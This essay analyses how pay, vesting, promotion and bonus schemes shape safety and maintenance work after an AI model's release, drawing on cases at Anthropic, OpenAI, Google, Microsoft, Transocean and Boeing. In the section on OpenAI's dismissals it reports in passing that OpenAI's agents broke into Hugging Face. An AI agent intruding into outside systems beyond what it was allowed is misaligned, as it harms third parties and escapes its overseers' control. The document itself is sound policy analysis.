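Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before any of his stock vested. He left in September 2026 after four months, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their stock vests.

He could not have known for certain how much those two months would be worth, because Anthropic's stock units also depended on the company listing its shares. It listed on November 19, around the time he would have reached six months.

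Coxon presented the loss as a reason to believe him, saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety at other companies after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. But Coxon still owns stock in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning covered the whole industry, so a general slowdown could cost him money, while trouble at Anthropic alone might help him. This makes it hard to say how much the warning cost him overall.

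He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He thought people at Anthropic sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped them justify pressing ahead.

His resignation is therefore not a case of an employee reporting a flaw in a released model. It does show that the prospect of a large sum within two months doesn't keep everyone from leaving. The people most worried about safety may be the least responsive to retention pay, and losing them could harm post-release work more than losing others. One resignation can't show how common this is, especially since an employee who stayed for the money would not have given an interview about it.

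### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. Tomek Korbak was on the safety team, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on alignment. The company said in its first statement, which appears in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

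The case involves post-release work indirectly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later let staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, study what had happened. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, and Korbak was their technical contact. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, did not connect them to this work.

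According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of that job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

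OpenAI replied on October 9. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note from OpenAI's research leaders, who wrote that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for doing so. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They did not describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

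*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) takes the researchers' side. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of a fault in OpenAI's systems, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni had been arranging a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning understandable to people, and said he had worked on it with OpenAI's executives and board. He was told he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

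Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers at AI companies, and their account of each case comes from the people who lost their jobs. OpenAI has an interest in its own version being believed and has published no evidence for it. Safety staff handle information that could help attackers, such as details of unrepaired flaws, so a company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks it. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissed staff had leaked such information.

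Most of OpenAI's staff are probably in a similar position, and they have to decide how freely to talk to the next outside evaluator. The safety engineer in the earlier example still has $1.2 million of her award to come. If the dismissals make her think that a frank conversation raises her risk of losing her job by five percentage points, she would expect it to cost her $60,000 on average, as much as the red-teamer lost when the share price fell.

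Paying an employee in cash instalments instead of stock would not reduce her fear of dismissal, because that fear comes from the pay she has yet to receive. If she were dismissed, she would lose $1.2 million in unpaid instalments just as she would lose $1.2 million in unvested stock. Cash protects her only from a fall in the share price. The more pay she is still owed, the more reason she has both to stay and to keep quiet.

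A company could reduce this conflict by continuing to pay instalments to anyone it dismisses during a safety dispute, until someone outside the company has reviewed the case. It would sometimes pay a person who really had leaked information, but for a few dozen safety staff the cost would be small compared with the size of these awards.

### Stock-market listings and limits on selling

OpenAI has not gone public. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported in September that the company would not do so in 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that the offering had been delayed to the first half of 2027. Its staff have been able to turn stock into cash through sales the company arranges. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares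 to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, according to Goldman.

Anthropic also arranged share sales before it listed. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback that let people with at least two years at the company sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. The two-year rule gave newer staff another reason to stay.

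Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. The listing met the second condition on the company's restricted stock units, which had kept them from vesting even for staff with enough years of service. Vesting now depends mainly on how long staff stay.

Employees can't sell everything at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* sets out the rules:

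- On the first day of trading, they could sell 10% of their shares.
- After Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027, they can sell another 35%.
- After that, most of them have to use a trading plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only in a five-day period around each set of quarterly results, and many then have to wait 60 days for the first sale.

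An employee who sells as much as these rules allow partly does for herself what Scholl wanted companies to do. If she starts with $3 million of vested stock and sells 45% of it, she has $1.65 million left. A disclosure that cuts the share price by 2% then costs her $33,000 instead of $60,000, assuming the price hasn't changed in the meantime. Her exposure will rise again as more stock vests.

Trading plans have mixed effects on reporting. Companies usually require them only of senior managers. Anthropic wants to reduce insider-trading risk and let executives discuss sensitive matters more openly with staff, which should help people who need to know about problems with a model. The plans also stop a red-teamer who finds a flaw from quickly selling her shares before she reports it.

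But they give her a reason to delay reporting a flaw. If her plan will sell $500,000 of stock in three weeks, reporting the flaw today could cost her $10,000 on that sale. If she waited, customers would spend those three weeks using a model she knows is flawed. A company could deal with this by recording the date she first noticed the flaw and having someone else decide when to disclose it.

The listing may also lead people to leave, as Bernstein found among inventors at other companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that directors, employees and consultants, apart from the founders, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Only a few weeks have passed since then, too few to tell whether more safety staff are resigning than before. The staggered sale dates might spread departures over 2027, since each one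 gives people a reason to stay until then.

Share prices have also moved far more than 2% for ordinary reasons. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* reports a fall of 8.8% on the second day of trading, which would have cost someone with $3 million of stock about $263,000. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* linked that day's early fall to investors' fears of insider selling. Compared with swings that large, the $60,000 may not matter much to a red-teamer.

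The founders have far more at stake, and they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sold about $280 million of stock after the listing and still held 202.8 million shares and stock units directly. At the share price of $87.64 reported by Asianet Newsable, a 2% fall would cost him about $355 million. Paying the red team in cash would not change the stake of the executives who decide how to respond to its reports.

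## Promotion for launches and for maintenance at Google

Stock and retention awards pay people for staying, whatever they work on, while promotion depends on which work they did. Launch-based promotion depends mainly on having shipped something new, and it can end work on a product without anyone deciding to end it.

Suppose an engineer launches a product and wins a promotion for it. She then asks to move to a new product, where she could add a second launch to her record instead of another year of bug fixes. Her replacement can't claim the first launch, so he soon starts looking for something new too. The product loses the people who understand it while it is still on sale.

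### How Google used to decide promotions

The best-known description of such a system is *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), by Michael Lynch, a former Google developer. Managers at Google could not promote the people who worked for them, or vote on their promotions. An engineer who wanted a promotion put together a "promo packet" of design documents, recommendations from teammates and short essays on why the work deserved promotion. A small committee of senior engineers and managers, who had never heard of the candidate, read the packet alongside a handful of others and decided within a day.

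Strangers are less likely to play favourites, and Lynch liked the system at first. But strangers don't know what a program was like before an engineer repaired it, so the engineer has to prove in the packet that the repair mattered.

For his first two years, Lynch looked after an old data pipeline, which often failed silently or produced wrong results. He fixed dozens of bugs, wrote automated tests and documented how it worked. The few available figures made the pipeline look worse. The bug count had risen because he was finding bugs, and recorded failures had risen because the pipeline now stopped when it met bad data instead of passing it on. Developers spent far less time on repairs, but nobody had measured that time. The committee turned him down because it couldn't see his impact on Google and he hadn't proven that he could handle technical complexity.

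Safety staff could easily run into the same problem. The number of known flaws goes up when a red-teamer improves the tests on a released model, as does the number of recorded incidents when an engineer repairs a detector that was missing misuse. A committee that saw only those two numbers would think the model had become less safe.

Lynch first responded by keeping better records. For example, he planned to count a set of false alarms before fixing them, so that a graph would show the decline. Later he did only the tasks that would help his case for promotion. He avoided maintenance altogether and ignored bugs unless they threatened his own launch. When managers gave his project to another team, two months of work became worthless to him because he had released nothing.

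In his last review he got the highest performance rating, which went to about 5% of employees. The committee agreed that he had done senior-level work for the six months in which he had been choosing tasks to help him get promoted. But it wanted a longer record, and he resigned.

All of this comes from one person, whom the committee had twice refused to promote. It is good evidence of how the system changed his own choice of work, but it doesn't show that most engineers reacted the same way or that any Google product declined as a result. Neither Lynch nor Google gives separate promotion rates for people who mostly launched products and people who mostly maintained them. Such rates would still need careful interpretation, because managers may assign launches to their strongest engineers.

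### What changed in 2022

In May 2022 Google introduced a new system called Googler Reviews and Development, or GRAD. Ryan writes in *Google rethinks employee reviews and promotions process* that promotion decisions now rest mainly with management, instead of a group of managers and peers. Google reviews performance once a year instead of twice, though Fortune (2022) notes that it still offers promotions twice a year.

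This should help people who do maintenance, because a manager has usually seen the system before and after the repair. Two years before Lynch left, his manager thought he was capable of senior work. But a manager whose own promotion depends on launches may value maintenance no more than the committee did.

Google still rates people by their impact. People Managing People's *Google Performance Review Guide* lists five grades, from "Not Enough Impact" to "Transformative Impact". Recruiting News Network's *Google tells employees more of them will be at risk* reports that an employee must have "achieved the near-impossible" to get the top grade. Google expected 22% of staff to get one of the two highest grades, down from 27% under the old system. Someone who spent the year preventing incidents would struggle to describe that work as transformative or near-impossible. Google's own description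 of GRAD doesn't mention maintenance and gives no figures on who wins promotion, so it is unclear whether the switch to GRAD made any difference to maintainers.

### Why firefighting earns more credit than prevention

Companies without Google's committees have the same problem. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from an engineer at a car company. It draws on more than a dozen case studies of improvement programmes in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors.

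In their model, output is the hours people work multiplied by the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Time spent on improvement raises capability after a delay, and capability gradually declines when nobody maintains it. A team that has fallen behind can catch up quickly by skipping improvement, because capability doesn't drop straight away.

A hypothetical team has 200 hours a week for a released model. It spends 160 hours investigating alerts, at one alert an hour, and 40 hours keeping its detection tools up to date. If it drops the upkeep, it can investigate 200 alerts in the first week. Suppose the tools then lose 3% of their usefulness each week as attackers change their methods.

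| Week | Alerts investigated with upkeep | Alerts investigated without upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 200 |
| 5 | 160 | 177 |
| 9 | 160 | 157 |
| 20 | 160 | 112 |

The team without upkeep is ahead for eight weeks, and its running total doesn't fall behind until week 17. Anthropic's recent releases came six to ten weeks apart, so a manager who compared the two teams at the next launch might well prefer the one that had stopped upkeep.

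Once output falls, managers push for more investigation, which leaves even less time for upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Managers find it hard to notice because they can't see everything their staff do. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager demands six more hours of output a week from each person. Staff find two of the hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting improvement and training. The manager sees only the six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three.

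Promotion then makes the trap harder to leave. A company that depends on last-minute rescues promotes the people who perform them. Over time they fill the senior jobs and tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that he had got his own position this way. At an AI laboratory, an engineer who worked all weekend to block a new attack would get far more notice than a colleague whose repair a month earlier had made another attack impossible.

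Repenning and Sterman describe two companies that partly escaped this problem. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but its plants were running less of the time. A team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game for staff. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. Plants weren't randomly assigned to the programme, so keener managers may account for some of the difference. Company-wide cuts later took people away from the programme.

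BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, started using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers expected because they had seen it happen in the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991, three years before the programme began, to 131 in 1998. Those figures come from people who worked on the programme, and BP's announcement in 1996 that it would close the refinery gave the remaining staff another reason to try harder. Still, an executive who judged the programme after six months would have seen only the extra cost.

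### Site reliability engineering

Google has a separate profession, site reliability engineering (SRE), for work after launch. It began in 2003 with a team of seven. According to the *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE, these engineers keep live services running and write software to replace the manual parts of the job.

Google judges product developers on how quickly they ship and site reliability engineers (SREs) on how reliable the service is, according to its *Embracing Risk*. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestion to put competing tasks in separate jobs, except that Google can measure reliability fairly well.

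There is less evidence that SREs have a separate career ladder. *Google's Software Engineering Organization*, Continuous Delivery 2.0's excerpt from a 2017 review by the Google engineer Fergus Henderson, lists SRE as a distinct role. ResumeGeni's *DevOps / SRE Engineer Hub*, a careers page and a weaker source, says SREs have their own promotion ladder and leaders at vice-president level.

A separate ladder can also mark people as second-class. The essay *Specialized roles* describes an unspoken ranking of engineering jobs, which becomes clearest when someone proposes a ladder for a new job. Google reduces this difference in status through hiring and transfers. Between 50% and 60% of SREs passed the standard hiring process for software engineers, and the rest came close to passing. People can also move easily between SRE and product teams.

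Google also caps operational work, such as answering alerts and handling tickets, at 50% of SREs' time. It measures how they spend their hours, and when a team exceeds the cap, it sends the excess work back to the product developers until the load falls. Developers who ship a troublesome service therefore have to do some of the extra work it creates. The cap also protects time for improvement when alerts pile up, which is when a team in the capability trap would cut that time. In surveys cited in O'Reilly's *Eliminating Toil*, SREs estimated that they spent an average of about 33% of their time on toil, or repetitive manual work, though an average can hide overloaded teams.

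Google pays engineers for being on call outside working hours, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Oncall Compensation for Software Engineers* calls it the only large technology company to do so in cash. In 2018, a site reliability engineer who had to respond within five minutes earned 66% of the normal hourly rate for out-of-hours duty, and one who had 30 minutes earned 33%, according to Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018). Payments above 15% of base salary needed a vice-president's approval. Someone with a 40-hour week would reach that cap after about 470 hours a year at the higher rate, or fewer than four full weeks of nights and weekends.

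Google pays site reliability engineers (SREs) for on-call hours even if no alert arrives, according to alienchow.dev's *Debugging SRE #2*. If they got a bonus for each incident handled instead, they would earn less when a service was well maintained and had few incidents.

### An error budget in numbers

The error budget ties launches to the live service's reliability. Product managers set a reliability target, and the gap between that target and 100% is the budget for failure. Over 30 days, a target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure, and a target of 99.99% allows just over four.

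Partial failures count proportionally, so if half of all requests fail for 40 minutes, the service uses 20 minutes of its budget. The table shows a made-up service with even traffic and a target of 99.9%, counting failures over the previous 30 days.

| Day | What happens | Minutes spent | Total in 30 days | New releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All requests fail for 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | Continue |
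| 12 | Half of requests fail for 40 minutes | 20 | 30 | Continue |
| 20 | A quarter of requests fail for an hour | 15 | 45 | Stop |
| 34 | The first failure is now too old to count | 0 | 35 | Resume |

Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) sets such rules for a game service, using a four-week window. When the service exceeds its error budget, the team halts every change except urgent repairs and security fixes. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review with at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. Thurgood stresses that the freeze is meant as permission for the team to work only on reliability, not as a punishment.

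The budget gives developers a reason to be careful, because a careless release can delay their next one. According to Google, developers themselves ask for more testing when the budget is nearly gone. Rewarding launches therefore also rewards some care for the live service, and nobody has to measure that care directly.

The rule works only if SREs have the authority to stop a launch, and Google acknowledges that a product team may not accept a freeze unless its own managers insist. A team that keeps running out of error budget can also choose a looser reliability target. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze drastic and a last resort, and recommends first agreeing to shift some time from features to reliability. These are Google's accounts of its own system, and they don't compare similar services with and without error budgets.

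### A ladder, a rotation and a trigger for safety staff

The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic discussed earlier don't describe how either company reviews or promotes its safety staff, so it's unclear from them whether Lynch's experience is common there. Parts of Google's design could still apply at either company.

A career ladder could count the flaws that a person finds in released models and helps to repair. A plain count would work badly, since forty trivial ways around a filter would outweigh one serious flaw. Counting only flaws in released models would also tempt a red-teamer who finds one a week before release to wait until afterward to report it. Giving the same credit before and after release would remove that reason to wait. The ladder would also need to credit the engineer who makes the repair, and people who prevent flaws would still need a way to show their work, such as the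 before-and-after records that Lynch learned to keep.

Rotation would let the same people do both launch work and monitoring. Google's *Being On-Call* limits on-call duty to 25% of an SRE's time. With two people on duty each week, that requires a team of eight. Over an eight-week release cycle, each member of an eight-person safety team would spend two weeks on the released models and six on other work. Developers share on-call duty with SREs in many of Google's rotations, an SRE explains in Google's *On-Call Rotations with Andrew Widdowson (APW)*. The people who trained a model could likewise take turns answering its alerts.

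Weekly rotation doesn't suit all post-release work. An investigator tracing a state-backed hacking group can't hand over everything she knows at the end of the week, so a laboratory would still need permanent investigators. Rotation also interrupts long projects, and under a launch-based promotion system the person on duty in launch week could lose credit unless reviewers counted monitoring weeks as fully as other weeks.

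The trigger is harder to copy. A laboratory might run 10,000 attacks a month against each model in use and stop new releases if more than 10 succeed, which corresponds to a target of resisting 99.9% of attacks. With so few successful attacks, chance has a large effect on the monthly count. If attacks are independent and a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, it will exceed the limit in about four months out of ten. At half that rate, it will do so about once in 70 months, so teams would have to aim well below the limit.

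The number of test attacks has to be set in advance because successful attackers rarely report themselves. Google's monitoring can count failed requests automatically, but a laboratory learns about most misuse only if it looks for it. If the trigger depended on how many flaws staff found, a team that wanted to launch would have a reason to stop looking. Someone outside that team should also choose the attacks and keep changing them, or engineers may fix only the weaknesses that those attacks expose.

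A freeze may also do less good for AI models than for ordinary software. Google attributes about 70% of its outages to changes in live systems, so stopping changes prevents failures directly. But attackers can find new ways to misuse a model even when nobody has changed it, so stopping releases would help mainly by freeing people to make repairs, provided that managers reassign them. The laboratory would have to exempt safety fixes, as Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes. A freeze would also sometimes delay a new model that is safer than the one it replaces.

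An error budget only suits failures that a company can tolerate in small numbers, such as a chatbot occasionally writing a convincing scam email. Google considers 100% the wrong reliability target for nearly everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. A model helping someone make a biological weapon belongs with those exceptions, and a single confirmed case should be enough to stop releases.

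## Bonuses tied to safety scores at Microsoft, Boeing and Transocean

Google's error budget gives developers a reason to care about reliability because it can delay their next launch. A more direct method is to include a safety score in the bonus formula, as Microsoft, Boeing and the oil-drilling company Transocean have done. Such a score is only useful if it covers the danger that matters most and people can't raise it by reporting fewer problems.

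### Microsoft's response to two breaches

In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts through Microsoft's systems. In early 2024 Microsoft found that Russian intelligence had got into the accounts of its own leaders. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated the Chinese attack and made 25 recommendations, 16 of which applied to Microsoft. In written testimony to Congress, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), the company's president accepted responsibility for every issue the panel had raised and acknowledged its finding that stronger steps would have prevented the Chinese attack.

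In May of that year, Microsoft had announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. In June, the board decided that from July 1, security would make up one-third of the individual performance assessment used to set each senior leader's bonus. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

Smith said the aim for ordinary employees was to reward everyone who finds a security problem, reports it and helps to fix it. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying new features. The instruction's effect depended on whether managers followed it when they wrote performance reviews.

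Nadella also took a smaller cash bonus for the year of the breaches. It would have been more than $10 million, but he asked the board to cut it by more than half because of his responsibility for security, according to Fortune (2024). This one-off cut came after the damage and depended on his asking for it, while the new formula was meant to make security count toward pay every year.

### What the security rating was worth

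Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), which reports executives' pay to shareholders, gives the first results, for the year to June 30, 2025. Nadella's target bonus was 300% of his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million. Revenue and operating income determined 70% of it. The board determined the other 30% by rating three equally weighted categories, including security, from 0% to 200% each.

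| Part of the bonus | Weight | Rating | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 70% | 117% | $6,142,500 |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1,050,000 |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1,200,000 |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1,162,500 |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9,555,000 |

The payment for each part is the target multiplied by that part's weight and rating. Nadella received about $1.05 million for security, or 11% of his bonus. His total pay was a record $96.5 million (Coacci, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella’s pay hits a record $96.5 million*), so the security rating determined about 1.1% of it.

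The worst possible rating would have cost him only that 1.1%, and the best would have added another $450,000. Most of his pay was stock, about $84.2 million according to GeekWire. A 1.25% rise in its value would have made up for a security rating of zero.

The stock awards also depend on performance, but none of their measures concerns security. The measures are growth in the cloud business, consumer services and Xbox, and Microsoft's share price relative to other large companies. Growth in Xbox revenue has a weight of 15% in the chief executive's target stock award of $50 million, which comes to $7.5 million. That is ten times the $750,000 tied to security, which has a weight of 10% in a target bonus of $7.5 million.

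A serious breach might also lower the value of his stock. This gives him a reason to avoid breaches that investors would notice, but he already had that reason before 2024.

Individual assessments determine half of the bonus for Microsoft's other top executives, so security can account for a slightly larger share of their pay than of Nadella's. Amy Hood, the finance chief, had a salary of $1 million, a target bonus of $2.5 million and a target stock award of $19.5 million. If security made up one-third of her individual assessment, it was worth about $417,000 at target, or 1.8% of her total target pay. The same calculation gives 1.25% for Nadella.

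Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in fiscal 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. She cites a report that weak Xbox revenue pulled down his cash bonus, but Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* puts the bonus at $10.3 million, higher than the year before. Both can be true if the bonus would have risen more without the weak Xbox revenue. Neither account gives the new security rating. If Microsoft kept the 2025 formula, security could have determined at most $1.5 million, or 1.7% of his pay.

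### The rating and the security record

The board rated Nadella above target on security, citing Microsoft's progress on all six parts of its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme of security repairs. It also cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers assigned to the initiative, the launch of a security programme with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural US hospitals.

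Smith had already given Congress the figure of 34,000 in June 2024, before the rated year began. Keeping that many people on the work for another year may well deserve credit, but it isn't a new achievement. Like most of the other reasons, the figure measures how much work Microsoft assigned to security. Shareholders can't tell from any of the reasons whether customers suffered fewer or smaller breaches than the year before.

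The first big test of Microsoft's safety-linked bonuses came in July 2025, within weeks of the end of its fiscal year. In May, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin had demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation. Microsoft issued a patch on July 8, but Reuters reported later that month that the patch had not fully fixed the problem. Attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations' servers before the company released emergency updates.

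The attacks came after fiscal 2025 ended, so a board that followed the calendar strictly would have left them out of that year's rating. But the flaw was in the product throughout the year, and Microsoft learned of it before the year ended. Annual scores often have this problem with released products, because damage from poor upkeep can appear after the bonus period ends. Paying part of the bonus later, as banks do, would leave time to account for that damage.

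A score based only on breaches would also be flawed, since a year with few known breaches may reflect luck or undetected intruders. The board's approach at least doesn't pay executives for a low count of reported flaws. One of its criteria is how well they identify risks, which rewards them for finding problems. But a rating based on judgment is hard to check, and 140% could reflect good performance, a lenient board, or some of both.

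### Transocean's best year for safety

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, while working on a well for BP. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. In its April 2011 proxy statement, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its "best year in safety performance". Its executives received about two-thirds of their target safety bonus.

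The company had followed its formula. Safety made up a quarter of the annual bonus, based on two measures. One was the rate of recordable injuries, a standard figure that covers any injury needing more than first aid. The other was potential severity, the sum of scores that staff gave each incident for how badly it could have hurt people.

The usual formula for the injury rate is

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

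where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Take an invented company whose employees work 40 million hours a year and suffer 160 recordable injuries, giving a rate of 0.80. The next year it has an explosion that kills or injures 28 people, but ordinary injuries fall to 130. The total is now 158, and the rate improves to 0.79.

This rate counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. The severity measure was supposed to correct for that, and it sensibly gave weight to incidents like a dropped pipe that narrowly misses someone. But it also added up incidents across the whole company, so one explosion couldn't outweigh a large fall in smaller incidents unless the scale gave the explosion a very high score.

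Transocean's board could have overruled the formula. According to press reports at the time, the board had withheld executives' bonuses for 2009 after four deaths that year. In 2011, only after public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

### Why few injuries don't mean a low risk of disaster

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety, and a crew can be excellent at the first and poor at the second. Personal safety concerns falls, cuts and crushed fingers, which gloves, handrails and careful habits can prevent. Process safety concerns keeping oil, gas and pressure under control, which depends on how the well is designed, on testing, and on maintaining equipment that may never be needed.

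On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That same day, the crew misread a pressure test that indicated the well wasn't sealed. Nobody was hurt in the test, so the mistake couldn't show up in an injury rate.

An independent panel had warned BP about this after an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005. The panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

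Paying people to avoid disasters instead of injuries doesn't solve the problem, because disasters are too rare. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of a disaster each year and pays a manager $100,000 for every year without one. On average she gets $98,000 a year. If she neglects maintenance and the risk triples to 6%, her average falls by only $4,000, to $94,000, and she will more likely than not collect the full bonus for a decade without a disaster.

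A useful score therefore has to measure the steps that lead to a disaster, such as failed tests, overdue inspections and unanswered alarms. These happen often enough to be counted, but most are recorded only if someone decides to report them.

### Boeing's change after the door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so others could repair rivets, and had put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had not recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

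In March 2024 Boeing changed its annual bonus plan so that safety and quality determined 60% of the bonus for employees of the division that makes airliners. Previously, financial results had determined 75%, and operational goals, which included safety and quality, the other 25%. The 60% share is far larger than security's share of Nadella's bonus, and the plan covers ordinary employees as well as executives.

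The effect of a weight that large depends on what goes into the score. In a May 2024 plan submitted to its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing promised to track measures such as the hours spent on rework and the number of unfinished jobs that follow an aircraft down the production line. These are much better than an accident count, because they change every week and unfinished work contributed to the door plug failure.

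Employees could also easily improve these measures dishonestly if bonuses depended on them. A mechanic can reduce recorded rework by not writing a repair down, which is how the door plug came to fly without bolts. The missing record would have slightly raised that aircraft's quality score if the score were based on recorded defects.

Some later signs were encouraging. In the spring of 2024 Boeing said that reports to its internal safety channel since January had risen by more than 500% compared with a year earlier. Much of that rise came before the new bonus could have influenced anyone, and the accident alone could have prompted people to speak up. In October 2025 the FAA let Boeing raise 737 MAX production to 42 aircraft a month from 38, the limit since the accident.

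The bonus can't be given much credit for either change, because Boeing also got a new chief executive, retrained its workers and had FAA inspectors in its factories. To separate the effect of the bonus, Boeing would have had to introduce it in some factories before others.

### Do safety bonuses reduce accidents or reports?

There is little research on schemes that reward workers for safety. The US Government Accountability Office (2012) found only six studies of them for its report *Workplace Safety and Health*. Two examined whether the schemes affected injury reporting, and neither found a relationship. The experts the office interviewed still believed that schemes based on injury rates could discourage reporting. The office estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had schemes based on injury rates and 14% had schemes that rewarded safe behaviour.

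Two studies are too few to rule out an effect, especially one that is hard to detect. If recorded injuries fall after a company introduces a bonus, its own records can't show whether work became safer or employees reported fewer of their injuries. A researcher needs a second injury count that the bonus doesn't influence.

*Organizational injury rate underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large construction project with medical records from the same site. In companies where employees thought management took safety seriously, 47% of the injuries that belonged in the log were missing from it, compared with 81% in companies with a poor safety climate. A contractor with a poor safety climate could therefore have a fairly good official record.

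The study shows that the figure used in many bonus formulas can miss most of what it is supposed to count, and that the error is largest where the danger may be greatest. It doesn't show that bonuses cause under-reporting, because it compared attitudes, not pay.

An injury is also harder to hide than a flaw in an AI model, since someone with a broken arm usually wants treatment. A flaw that a red-teamer never looks for leaves no trace until an attacker uses it, so an AI company has more reason than a builder to worry about how bonuses affect reporting.

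The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, allows bonuses based on injury rates. In 2018 it advised employers to balance them with other measures, such as rewarding employees for identifying unsafe conditions and checking whether they felt free to report injuries. The first measure resembles Smith's proposal for Microsoft.

### Three scores for one released model

An AI company could pay its safety staff for keeping the number of reported flaws low, repairing flaws quickly, or catching flaws planted as a test. A hypothetical year shows how much these scores can differ.

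A team looks after one released model. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so 50 new flaws appear each quarter. In the first quarter the team searches hard and finds 80% of them. Then it shifts its attention to the next launch, and by the fourth quarter it finds only 20%. Repairs get faster over the year because the team has fewer to make. Each quarter, a separate group plants 20 flaws of the same kinds, and the team catches these at the same rate as real ones.

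The company tries three bonus formulas:

- $100,000 a quarter, minus $2,000 for each flaw reported
- $10,000 for each day by which the average repair beats a limit of 12 days
- $5,000 for each planted flaw caught

| Quarter | Real flaws missed | Flaws reported (bonus) | Days to repair (bonus) | Planted flaws caught (bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 ($20,000) | 10 ($20,000) | 16 ($80,000) |
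| 2 | 20 | 30 ($40,000) | 8 ($40,000) | 12 ($60,000) |
| 3 | 30 | 20 ($60,000) | 6 ($60,000) | 8 ($40,000) |
| 4 | 40 | 10 ($80,000) | 4 ($80,000) | 4 ($20,000) |

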